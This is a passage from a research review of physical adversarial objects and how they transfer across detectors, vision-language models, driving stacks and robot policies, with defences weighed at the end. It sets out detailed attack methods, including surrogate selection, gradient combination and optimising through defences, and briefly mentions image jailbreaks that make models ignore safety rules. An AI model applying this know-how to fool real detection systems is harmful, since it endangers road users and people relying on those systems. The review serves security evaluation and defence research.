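The toy-car comparison leaves out PGA, the same group's earlier method. Including photographs of a printed PGA pattern would have directly tested whether removing PGA's view-dependent colours narrows the gap between rendered and fabricated objects.

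## Do the objects fool models they were not designed against?

Adversarial objects often fool models they were not designed against, but how often depends heavily on the model. In simulation, a clothing pattern designed against the detector Faster R-CNN hid its wearer from a closely related detector in 92% of images and from an older, unrelated one in 18%. The best vehicle patterns stop most older detectors from finding a car but have much less effect on two larger ones.

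Transfer matters because an outsider seldom has the deployed model and so has to design the object against another one, called a surrogate.

### Why models share errors

Let g_A be the gradient of the surrogate's loss with respect to the texture, and g_B the gradient for another model. A small step of size η against g_A changes the other model's loss by about

−η · (g_A · g_B) = −η · ‖g_A‖ · ‖g_B‖ · cos θ

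where θ is the angle between the gradients. Suppose that g_A = (3, 4) for two texture points. If g_B = (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the step lowers the other model's loss almost as much as the surrogate's. If g_B = (4, −3), the cosine is zero and the step has no effect on the other model. Two unrelated directions in a texture with thousands of points are nearly always close to perpendicular, so transfer requires the models to have learned something in common.

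Researchers disagree about why adversarial changes fool models they were not designed against. An early suggestion, from 2015, was that the changes line up with a model's weights. Later work found that this does not hold for models trained on ImageNet, according to *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025). *RobustBlack* (2024) lists several other proposals, including that models rely on "non-robust" features, which help them predict labels but people don't perceive.

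*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) attributes transfer to the way networks arrange features internally. When a network stores many features in few dimensions, the features overlap, which an attack can exploit. In pairs of networks trained from different random starts, 98% of attacks transferred when the training data led both networks to similar arrangements, compared with 33% for partly similar arrangements and 5% for unrelated ones.

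Shared training also seems to help attacks transfer. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that one attack transferred best between detectors with the same backbone, the part of a network that extracts features. For another attack, which used EOT, shared pretraining and training data mattered more. Published transfer rates could therefore overstate how well attacks work on deployed systems. For example, all six detectors in the main test of *R-PGA* were trained on the same public image collection, COCO, whereas a company may train its detector on its own recordings.

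### Results on unseen models

Liu and colleagues tested 5,000 lights and shapes designed against ResNet on four other classifiers. The table shows how often each one erred.

| What changed | AlexNet | SqueezeNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 81.2% | 78.6% | 65.0% | 43.5% |
| Shape | 70.3% | 71.1% | 58.9% | 40.1% |

These rates probably overstate transfer. AlexNet and SqueezeNet, which erred most, are also the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, and DenseNet is the most accurate. The results don't include the four classifiers' error rates on the unaltered scenes, so the attack may not have caused all of the errors.

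Hu and colleagues included such a control for AdvCaT, their camouflage clothing. They designed one pattern against each of three detectors and tested all three patterns on six. The table gives the share of simulated images in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Pattern designed against | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | Deformable DETR | DETR | YOLOv3 | YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (random camouflage) | 0.9% | 0.5% | 5.8% | 5.0% | 3.3% | 2.1% |
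| Faster R-CNN | 99.4% | 92.2% | 65.1% | 36.1% | 28.2% | 18.1% |
| Deformable DETR | 71.7% | 44.0% | 88.8% | 48.2% | 23.3% | 16.4% |
| YOLOv3 | 23.7% | 12.7% | 27.3% | 15.6% | 94.6% | 20.3% |

The paper's main text gives 23.26% for the Faster R-CNN pattern on YOLOv3, but its full results list 28.21% for that pattern and 23.26% for the Deformable DETR pattern.

Every pattern did better than random camouflage on every detector, so some of the effect always transferred. The 92% on Mask R-CNN is weak evidence of general transfer, because Mask R-CNN is Faster R-CNN with an added part that outlines each object. The 65% on Deformable DETR is stronger evidence, because that detector finds objects differently. The YOLOv3 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only a fifth of images, so transfer can be weak even within a family of detectors. Hu and colleagues accept that transfer is "not universal"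 and suggest designing patterns against several models.

Vehicle patterns also transfer unevenly. The next table gives AP@0.5 for a plain car and for the two Gaussian-splatting patterns, both designed against YOLOv3. DINO is a large transformer-based detector, and GLIP is a detector trained to match phrases to parts of an image.

| Detector | Plain car | PGA | *R-PGA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (attacked) | 52.5% | 3.2% | 2.3% |
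| YOLOX | 74.0% | 30.2% | 3.3% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.1% | 6.2% | 2.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.7% | 15.3% | 5.7% |
| Deformable DETR | 58.8% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| PVT | 73.1% | 33.8% | 25.2% |
| DINO | 89.9% | 83.2% | 74.2% |
| GLIP | 93.9% | 72.6% | 67.5% |

The *R-PGA* pattern lowers the average score of the five older detectors it was not designed against from 65.1% to 7.7%. But it removes only 17% of DINO's score and 28% of GLIP's. The paper describes this as "effectively compromising even the most advanced large-scale vision systems", which is too strong for detectors that still score 74% and 67%.

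DINO and GLIP also detected the plain car much more reliably than the older detectors did, so the older detectors may have been closer to failing even without the pattern. But accuracy on the plain car can't be the whole explanation, because YOLOX and PVT had almost the same score on it, yet the pattern reduced YOLOX's score to 3% and PVT's to only 25%.

Transfer seems to be harder still when the attacker wants a precise error. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes vehicle patterns that make a 3D detector misjudge where a car is. The best pattern shifted the car's estimated position by only 0.13 metres in the final frame when it was used against a different detector. The paper suggests this is because each detector converts camera images into a map of the road differently.

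### Designing against several models at once

*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* presents JMOF, a method that designs one vehicle pattern against four detectors. Liu, Wang and colleagues chose the detectors by measuring the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of candidates. They started with the least similar pair, then repeatedly added the candidate whose highest similarity to any chosen model was lowest. For example, a candidate with similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 to the first two models would be chosen over one with 0.5 and 0.1. They ended up with YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet.

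The loss has two main parts. The detection loss lowers the confidence of every box that overlaps the car with an IoU above 0.3, whatever its label. The feature loss weakens the detector's internal response to the car and evens out the peaks in that response.

Different models can pull the same paint in opposite directions. JMOF handles these conflicts separately in each patch of 16 × 16 texture points, since models may agree about the roof but not the door. Suppose that two models' gradients for two texture points are

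g₁ = (3, 1) and g₂ = (−3, 1)

The two models' gradients have opposite signs for the first point and the same sign for the second. Their plain average is (0, 1). JMOF replaces the gradients with the perpendicular pair (2.24, 2.24) and (−2.24, 2.24), whose average is (0, 2.24). This step has the same direction as the plain average but is more than twice as long, so the texture changes faster where the gradients have the same sign. The full method also gives more weight to models that are harder to fool.

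The formula for this procedure makes the gradients perpendicular and equally long, so the length of their weighted sum no longer depends on how much the original gradients conflicted. Liu, Wang and colleagues write that the procedure also shortens the step where models conflict strongly, but their formula doesn't do that.

The table gives the share of images in which the detector's confidence in the car was below 50%.

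| Version | Four attacked detectors | Unseen convolutional detectors | Unseen transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, simulated | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.0% |
| No feature loss | 57.9% | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| No detection loss | 40.7% | 41.7% | 47.0% |
| Conflicts handled over the whole texture | 62.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% |
| Full method, 1:18 model car | 65.7% | 72.8% | 70.6% |

The pattern fooled unseen detectors slightly more often than the four it was optimised on, possibly because the selection procedure favours unusual models, which are hard to fool with a single pattern. Liu, Wang and colleagues credit the feature loss with improving transfer, but removing it weakened the attack most on those four detectors, so the loss seems to strengthen the attack generally.

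The choice of surrogates mattered. Two similar detectors, Faster R-CNN and Cascade R-CNN, made a much worse pair than two dissimilar ones. Adding a fifth detector to the chosen four barely helped. A pattern made with Swin-T alone transferred better to convolutional detectors than one made with YOLOv3 alone, even though Swin-T is a transformer. The cosine formula would predict this, because Swin-T's gradients were closer to those of the convolutional detectors.

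The choice of surrogate models may also explain part of DINO's resistance to *R-PGA*. Liu, Wang and colleagues designed a pattern against Swin-T and YOLOv3 together, and it lowered the score of a version of DINO from 80.7% to 16.6%. The two tests used different images and possibly different versions of DINO, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that DINO isn't inherently resistant to vehicle patterns.

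The same pattern transferred less well to semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel. It reduced the overlap between the true car region and the region MaskFormer predicted from 85% to 55%, but for another model, SAN, the overlap fell only from 84% to 80%. Designing against a detector and a segmentation model together lowered the overlap to 27% for MaskFormer and 63% for SAN. Using several models takes more memory and computing time at every step.

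### When does a box count as a detection?

Changing the scoring rule can turn a nearly perfect attack into a failure. Hu and colleagues showed this by scoring the same patterns on Faster R-CNN with four IoU thresholds. An attack counted as successful if no box with confidence of at least 0.5 reached the IoU threshold.

| Pattern | IoU 0.01 | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 1.02% | 1.02% | 1.04% | 1.10% |
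| AdvTexture | 1.44% | 21.73% | 87.05% | 99.98% |
| AdvCaT | 95.18% | 99.21% | 99.40% | 99.52% |

AdvTexture looks slightly better than AdvCaT at a threshold of 0.5, but barely better than random camouflage at 0.01. The detector usually responded to the person wearing AdvTexture but drew the box inaccurately.

Suppose a person fills an area of 60 by 180 pixels. A box of 60 by 45 pixels around the head and shoulders has an IoU of 0.25, and so does a box of 120 by 360 pixels with the person inside it. A security guard would see an alert for either box, but both count as misses at a threshold of 0.5 and as detections at a threshold of 0.1.

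The 0.5 rule makes sense for photographs of crowds, where a neighbour's box could be mistaken for the person's at a lower threshold. A threshold of 0.01 is too loose, because a stray box that barely touches the person counts as a detection. Hu and colleagues therefore chose 0.1 for their other tests. *VFACamou* (2026), a more recent clothing method, uses the same threshold.

The vehicle results above also depend on their scoring rules. If a pattern lowers a detector's confidence from 0.55 to 0.45 in every image, every image counts as a success under JMOF's measure. AP might not change, because it uses confidence only to rank the boxes.

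### Vision-language models

Patterns designed against detectors have some effect on a vision-language model for driving, but much less than a pattern designed against the model itself. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Kong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds on Dolphins, which answers questions about road scenes. The paper's own pattern targets the parts of Dolphins that turn an image into input for its language model. The optimiser makes the internal features of the painted car as different as possible from those of the plain car. The table gives success rates for three kinds of task.

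| Pattern | Planning | Prediction | Perception | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FCA | 26% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| DAS | 36% | 16% | 5% | 19% |
| RAUCA | 14% | 40% | 18% | 24% |
| Kong and colleagues | 78% | 56% | 28% | 54% |

The paper gives the average for DAS as 22%, which doesn't match the three rates for DAS. Kong and colleagues used the internals of Dolphins to design their pattern, so only the rows for FCA, DAS and RAUCA measure transfer.

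The result here also depends on how the answers are scored. Kong and colleagues measured how closely the wording of the model's answers matched its answers for the plain car. A random pattern lowered this score from 1 to 0.60, and their pattern lowered it to 0.41, so the random pattern alone produced two-thirds of the drop. Much of that may be harmless rewording. The difference was much clearer when a language model rated the answers out of 10, with the random pattern scoring 8.2 and theirs 4.3.

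Attacks on one vision-language model may not carry over to another. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) cites earlier findings that image "jailbreaks", pictures that make a model ignore its safety rules, don't transfer between such models. It offers an explanation using two networks that give identical outputs but arrange their internal features differently. Any change to the input affects both equally, but a direct change to one network's features may have no effect on the other. This is only indirect evidence about adversarial objects, because they change the input and aim to cause misrecognition rather than a jailbreak.

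There is little physical evidence either way. In April 2026, Zhao and colleagues described their attack with coloured torchlight as the first physical attack on vision-language models, and noted that most earlier attacks were purely digital. No one appears to have published a test of a manufactured adversarial object on the leading general-purpose models of late 2026.

### Independent comparisons

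Most of these results come from researchers testing their own method against older ones. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead compared 23 published attacks on 48 detectors under identical conditions in CARLA. Its overall test used 7,200 images per attack, with ten kinds of weather, five distances and 16 camera directions. It measured an attack's success by the relative fall in a detection score, mainly recall.

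Some vehicle patterns, such as ACTIVE, exceeded 70%, while others stayed below 20%. Most worked poorly against newer detectors, including recent YOLO versions and RTMDet, but the detectors best at ordinary detection were not always the hardest to fool. Attacks on person detectors did worse, mostly scoring below 20%. Lian and colleagues attribute this to the attacks' reliance on flat patches, which work only under particular conditions.

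Attacks generally did worse in the benchmark than in their original papers. Lian and colleagues suggest this is because their detectors are more robust and their conditions more varied. A pattern may also become less effective when transferred to a different virtual car or body.

AdvTexture was the best attack on person detectors in the benchmark, ranking above AdvCaT. The main measure was recall at a threshold of 0.5, which the paper calls a confidence threshold but which is normally an IoU threshold. If it is an IoU threshold here too, detections with badly drawn boxes counted as misses, and that is the scoring rule that makes AdvTexture look strongest.

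More recent work has narrower controls. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested camouflage patches on several YOLO architectures and compared each patch with a reference pattern. The optimised patches lowered average precision by a further 37% on average. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) argues that success rates from video frames of physical tests can't be compared fairly, because distance, angle and light vary between recordings. It proposes a controlled set-up inspired by studies that displayed patches on screens. Researchers can swap patterns on a screen without moving anything else, but a flat screen can't reproduce a pattern wrapped around a car.

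## Do adversarial objects mislead whole robots and driving systems?

Adversarial objects have made two real robots fail simple tasks in more than half of trials, but neither experiment included a failure rate with ordinary objects. The evidence of effects on driving comes from simulators, where altered objects have led cars to run stop signs and hit other vehicles. Printed patches mostly had no effect on four commercial car models. There appears to be no published test in which a 3D object designed with a differentiable renderer changed how a full-size car drove.

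### Why a wrong frame may not matter

In a driving system, a detector examines each camera frame separately, a tracker links the detected boxes from successive frames into a path for each object, and a planner uses those paths to choose the car's speed and route. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) describes the two thresholds that control a tracker. The tracker adds an object to its list only after the detector has found it in H frames in a row, and removes it only after R frames in a row without a match. The paper uses H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames per second.

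If a pattern hides an object in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of hiding it throughout a given run of 60 frames is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%. At 98% per frame, the chance is still only 30%. Real detection errors tend to cluster, so long runs of missed detections are more likely than they would be if frames were independent.

Whether a detection error prevents a car from stopping in time also depends on distance. A car travelling at speed v and braking at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, which is 15 metres at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and 6 m/s². The car covers 27 metres in 60 frames, so a stop sign that the tracker adds at 40 metres is still on its list at 15 metres, even if the detector never finds it again. Errors closer than 15 metres come too late to prevent a stop. A second sensor may also detect what the camera misses, though the traffic cone described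 earlier went undetected by a camera and a LiDAR scanner at the same time.

Tracking can also make a brief error last longer. Jia and colleagues replaced a car's bounding box with one shifted slightly to the side, which gave the tracker a false sideways velocity. The tracked position then drifted away from the real car, and the tracker needed six more frames to add the car again. Shifting the box for three frames in a row worked nearly every time, while hiding the car for three frames worked at most 25% of the time. However, they edited recorded video and computed a new patch for each frame, which a printed pattern can't reproduce.

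### Stop signs that the car still obeyed

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published attacks on stop signs make a car break the law. They printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the signs at each distance. They then drove a simulated car with a working tracker, planner and controls towards a stop sign at 25 to 35 mph, randomly deleting detections to match the measured rates.

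The attacks hid the signs in up to 71.2% of frames on average, but the car never ran a sign at any speed where it reliably stopped for a plain one. The patterns failed at the distances that mattered for braking. In one case, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, just before the car had to brake.

The 71.2% figure, for the detector YOLOv2, is also misleading because it averages nine distance ranges, and YOLOv2 never detected even the plain sign beyond 20 metres. Its miss rate for the plain sign, averaged the same way, was 66%.

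Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's motion and braking distance. A sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At a steady speed, the number of frames at each apparent size is proportional to 1/s², so the sign is around 30 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is around 60. Earlier attacks sampled all sizes equally. The new attacks sample sizes in proportion to 1/s² and leave out distances too short for braking. The table gives the share of ten simulated drives in which the car ran the sign. RP2 and FTE are earlier methods of designing the patterns.

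| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% (with extra smoothing) |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The original finding of no effect therefore came from how researchers designed the attacks, not from a general immunity to them. It also depended on the car's settings. Across six combinations of tracker and brake settings at 35 mph, the unmodified FTE attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. With an adversarial T-shirt, the simulated car hit a pedestrian in 47% of runs, and in 82% after the redesign, but there was no test with an ordinary T-shirt for comparison. Deleting detections independently in each frame probably understates the danger, because real misses last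 for more consecutive frames.

### Tests on commercial cars

Members of the same group later tested printed signs on four car models from top-selling US brands (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patches against public detectors as surrogates. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate detector and car, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the sign every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against detectors the attacks weren't designed for.

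One likely reason is that these cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. An attack that hides a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are ten such moments and the attack works 90% of the time at each, it hides the sign from the car only 35% of the time. An attack that creates a false sign needs just one success, so with a 10% chance at each of ten moments it would work 65% of the time. These attacks used flat patches on flat signs, and a memory for signs wouldn't necessarily help with a moving car or a pedestrian.

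Other driving functions may be easier to attack. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026), Takami Sato and colleagues showed that a patterned patch on the road can make a lane-centring system steer the car out of its lane before the driver can react.

### A patterned car in front of a simulated one

Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) report the clearest system-level result for a full 3D texture in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale*. They attacked stereo vision, which estimates distance from disparity, the sideways shift of an object between two cameras' images. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras 0.5 metres apart, an object at 10 metres shifts by 35 pixels and one at 30 metres by 12. They optimised a texture to make the stereo network give a car the same depth as its surroundings. A differentiable renderer drew the car from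 both cameras' true positions, so that the two images were consistent.

Zhao and colleagues tested the textures in CARLA with Apollo's driving software. The car behind hit the patterned car in 62% to 76% of runs, depending on the stereo network. It never hit a car with a plain or random texture, and it hit cars carrying two earlier flat-patch designs in 4% to 17% of runs. The random-texture control makes this strong evidence within the simulator, though the paper doesn't give the number of runs. In a much narrower physical test, they photographed a 1:30 scale model with two phones. The pattern still disrupted the depth estimates, but no vehicle acted on them.

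Some newer systems use one network to plan a path directly from the images, without a separate detection step. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested four such planners against a patch designed to work in any frame. For DiffusionDrive, the share of plans that came dangerously close to a collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%. On one recorded drive, a random texture left collision rates unchanged for all four planners. The images came from recorded drives, so they couldn't show what the car would have seen after its first wrong move.

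### Getting gradients from a simulator that has none

MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics, doesn't provide derivatives of its images, and neither does CARLA. Researchers usually get around this with the pasting method from the work on vehicle patterns, in which the simulator draws the scene, a differentiable renderer draws the object, and a mask m combines the two images.

For a robot, the model turns the combined image I into an action a, such as a movement of the gripper. If I_diff is the differentiable renderer's picture of the object, the gradient for the texture T is

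∂ℒ/∂T = Σ (∂ℒ/∂a) · (∂a/∂I) · m · (∂I_diff/∂T), summed over all pixels

This gradient covers only one moment. The action also moves the robot, and often its camera, which changes the next image, but the gradient omits that effect. Researchers therefore run the robot, collect the views it encounters and optimise the texture for them.

The two renderers must agree closely, so *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) copies the object's position, the camera and the lights from MuJoCo into nvdiffrast at every step. The full attack made a robot model fail 88% of its tasks, compared with 77% without matching lights and 66% without matching positions. Combining the renderers had little effect by itself, raising the failure rate with ordinary objects by at most 1.2 percentage points.

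UNDREAM, which Phute and colleagues introduced in October 2025, puts the texture on the object inside Unreal Engine rather than pasting it, so the scene's light, shadows and weather affect it. It uses the matching Mitsuba scene described earlier only to compute the gradient. Researchers can use UNDREAM to optimise a pattern on an object of any shape along a chosen camera path. The team demonstrated it on a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella.

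UNDREAM measures the texture's effect on only one model, DETR. When each texture value could change by up to 50 out of 255, mean average precision fell from 100% to 40–45%, depending on the optimiser. With no limit, it fell to 14–16%. The 6.9% quoted earlier appears in the paper's text but not in its table of results. The camera follows a preset path and no vehicle responds to the detector, so UNDREAM tests detection under realistic conditions, not driving.

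Its successor, *ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026), optimised textures in 86 scored combinations of object, weather, detector and camera path. The attack succeeded in 40 of them, meaning that it lowered average precision below 0.5. Camera movement mattered a lot, with a success rate of 78% for a still, raised camera and 20% for a flyover. *ALLUDE* also tested fixed textures on one car, using DETR at noon. The table gives average precision, so lower figures mean a stronger attack.

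| Texture | Still, raised camera | Flyover | Close orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| FCA | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| RAUCA | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE's own | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

ALLUDE's texture hid the car completely from the still camera, but did no better than random colours when the camera moved. RAUCA kept about half its effect with the moving camera. Phute and colleagues also report that their texture hid the car from the still camera in all nine weather conditions, but random colours nearly did the same in five of them.

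### When the model moves the camera

On a robot with a camera on its wrist, each command changes what the camera sees next, so an attack can undo its own effect. If an adversarial pattern makes the arm turn away, the pattern leaves the camera's view and the next commands are correct again.

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, demonstrated this with a network that turns camera images directly into movements. They had trained it to move a gripper to a can of soup, and they optimised the texture of a mustard bottle nearby. When the loss rewarded any deviation from the correct movement, the robot failed to reach the can in only 15% of simulated trials. They then used a loss that rewards moving towards the bottle:

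ℒ = 1 − cos φ + 0.1 · r

where φ is the angle between the gripper's heading and the direction of the bottle, and r is the remaining distance. Each error now keeps the pattern in view. With a further term that makes the network's output depend more on the bottle and less on the can, the failure rate rose to 82%. Every trial began from a position where the robot could normally succeed, but there was no random-texture control.

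Training order also mattered. Starting with distant views and moving closer gave the 82%, compared with 75% for mixing all distances and 69% for starting close. A solid object worked better than a flat one when viewed from the side. At viewing angles of 60 to 70 degrees, the gripper went to the solid patterned object in 40% of trials, compared with 15% for a thin slab with a pattern on top.

Lee and colleagues then tested patterned cubes and cylinders on a real Fetch robot in two settings, with 30 trials for each object and setting.

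| Setting and object | Failed, simulated | Failed, real | Went to the patterned object, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup can, cube | 81% | 73% | 60% |
| Soup can, cylinder | 85% | 77% | 73% |
| Cube-shaped target, cube | 83% | 60% | 50% |
| Cube-shaped target, cylinder | 85% | 63% | 53% |

The last column is the most convincing, since a merely unreliable robot would be unlikely to go to the wrong object so often. But the task was only to bring the gripper within 10 cm of a target, and 30 trials leave a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

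### Robots that follow instructions

*Tex3D* attacks vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Chen and colleagues put an adversarial pattern on the object the robot has to handle. A task can last hundreds of frames, so they give more weight to frames where the image is changing quickly, such as the moment of grasping. With this weighting, one model, OpenVLA, failed 88% of the time, compared with 82% when all frames had equal weight.

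The table gives average failure rates for four models tested on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, with 50 trials per task. The untargeted attack is optimised to cause any kind of wrong movement, and the targeted one to steer the gripper towards a chosen alternative.

| Model | Ordinary texture | Random noise | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24% | 31% | 88% | 91% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5% | 7% | 76% | 79% |
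| π0 | 5% | 11% | 72% | 73% |
| π0.5 | 3% | 7% | 69% | 71% |

Random noise raised the failure rate by at most 7 percentage points, and plain colour changes had similarly small effects, so unfamiliar appearance explains little of the failure. The adversarial patterns had some effect on other models too. Patterns designed against OpenVLA made π0.5 fail 28% to 37% of the time, depending on the type of task.

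Chen and colleagues 3D-printed the objects and ran each task 100 times on a Franka robot arm. The arm failed in about 67% of trials with the patterned objects, compared with 41% to 51% with a flat adversarial patch and 50% to 57% with a patch optimised using EOT. The main results don't include the arm's failure rate with plain objects. That rate was presumably no higher than 41%, the lowest rate with a flat patch, in which case the texture raised the failure rate by at least 26 percentage points.

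## What defends against adversarial objects?

Training the model on adversarial examples and moving the camera to gather more views have the best published results, though most of the evidence comes from simulation. Filters that mask suspicious regions work against small, noisy patches but do badly against camouflage and patterns that cover a whole body. Nearly every defence becomes much less effective when the attacker takes it into account while designing the object.

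### Rendered oranges in the training set

Adversarial training shows a model adversarial examples with their correct labels while it learns. With rendered examples, training adjusts the model's weights to minimise

E[ max J(R(S; P, L), y) ]

where J is the cost for the true label y, and the maximum runs over whatever the attacker may change in the scene.

In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu and colleagues applied adversarial training to lighting. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and added 100 rendered images of oranges, about 0.17% of the training set. In every pass through the training data, an optimiser changed the lighting in each rendered image until the current classifier made an error or 30 steps had passed. Slight changes were enough to cause errors early in training, but later the optimiser needed drastic changes and sometimes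 failed.

They then took 500 test photographs of real oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on the fruit. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks for each kind of training.

| Training images | Accuracy on real oranges |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 4.6% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges under random lighting | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-100 and 100 oranges under adversarial lighting | 65.8% |

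Accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test images was about 77% in all three cases. Both additions supplied rendered oranges, so optimising the light accounts for only the rise from 40.4% to 65.8%, not the full rise from 4.6%.

The experiment supports only a narrow conclusion because it used one class of object in one laboratory. Every test photograph showed an orange, so a network that had only become more likely to label images "orange" under strange lighting would also have scored higher. The ordinary CIFAR-100 images might not expose this bias, but photographs of apples and lemons under the same projector would have. Liu and colleagues also don't describe optimising the projected patterns to fool the networks, so the experiment tested resistance to unusual light and not to an attacker. They call the work preliminary.

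### Training on viewpoints and patches

*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* applies adversarial training to camera positions. Its method, VIAT, uses neural radiance fields of 1,000 digital objects, ten from each of 100 classes, with one per class held out for testing. Finding the worst views of every object in every pass would take too long, so VIAT updates them for only one object per class each time and often reuses the misleading views of another object in the same class. This works because objects in the same class, such as sofas, tend to fool a classifier from similar angles.

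The table gives the ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy. GMVFool is VIAT's search for misleading views. ViewFool is an earlier search by Dong and colleagues that this version of VIAT did not use in training.

| Training | Ordinary photographs | ViewFool views | GMVFool views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 85.6% | 8.3% | 9.0% |
| With random views | 85.8% | 34.8% | 33.5% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.8% | 59.6% |

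VIAT barely reduced ordinary accuracy, and training on random views alone gave about half its benefit. The gains on real photographs were much smaller. Accuracy rose by 0.5 to 5.5 percentage points on five kinds of object filmed in everyday settings, and from 35.9% to 37.4% on ObjectNet, which includes photographs from unusual viewpoints. The paper also reports that a VIAT-trained network scored 75.5% on a new benchmark of misleading views, where the best of 40 other models scored 29.4%. However, the benchmark appears to use the same 1,000 objects, and the network had trained on nine-tenths of them.

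*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on flat patches and tested them on adversarial clothing, which the training had not included. PBCAT places a square patch at random inside each object's box, divides it into smaller squares, and keeps the half with the largest gradients. It also adds faint noise, at most 4/255, to the whole image. Doubling the patch size made the detector less robust, perhaps because a large patch destroys too much information about the object. A Faster R-CNN detector trained with PBCAT had an average precision of 60.2% against AdvTexture and 56.4% against AdvCaT, even though the attacker could optimise against the defended detector. The AdvTexture result was 29.7 points higher than with the best earlier defence.

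Adversarial training can reduce ordinary accuracy. In a face-recognition test in *Embodied Active Defense* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), training on adversarial patches lowered accuracy from 88.9% to 79.6%. The training also gave little protection. Patches optimised against the trained model still let an attacker impersonate someone else in 90% of trials.

### Letting the attacker optimise through the defence

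A defence can look strong because the attacker in the test ignored it. If a filter h cleans each image before the model g receives it, a fair test lets the attacker choose the object S′ that minimises

E[ ℒ(g(h(R(S′; P, L)))) ]

The chain rule then gains one factor, the derivative of the filter. Some filters have no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for instance, rounds numbers. If it rounds 0.37 to 0.4, it also rounds 0.38 to 0.4, so the slope is zero. Attackers usually run the real filter forwards but replace it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. The simplest approximation returns its input unchanged, so its slope is 1. If the defence involves random choices, the attacker averages over them with EOT.

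Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, measured the difference with printed clothes. They used AdvCaT's 3D rendering method but did not require the pattern to look like camouflage. They designed one outfit against an undefended Faster R-CNN and a second, joint outfit against that detector plus two defended versions, one adversarially trained and one with feature clipping, which limits unusually strong internal responses. Two people wore the clothes and turned in front of a camera. The table gives the share of frames in which each detector missed the wearer.

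| Defence | How it works | Outfit for the undefended detector | Joint outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on faint whole-image noise | 5% | 65% |
| FNC | Clips strong internal features | 95% | 98% |
| APE | Clips unusual features in suspicious regions | 92% | 95% |
| LGS | Suppresses abrupt changes between pixels | 28% | 83% |
| IDBD | Filters regions with high entropy and steep gradients | 25% | 70% |
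| Jedi | Finds high-entropy regions and paints over them | 79% | 88% |
| SAC | Outlines patches with a trained network and removes them | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | Locates patches with a trained detector | 96% | 96% |
| UDF | Adds a protective border to the image | 73% | 81% |

Adversarial training looks excellent in the third column but poor in the fourth. An outfit designed against the adversarially trained detector alone did even better, with 77%. The joint outfit also beat LGS and IDBD, although Zhang and colleagues had not optimised it through either defence, so a dedicated attack might do more damage. However, their IoU threshold of 0.5 makes the attacks look stronger, because it also counts badly drawn boxes as misses. They did not test PBCAT.

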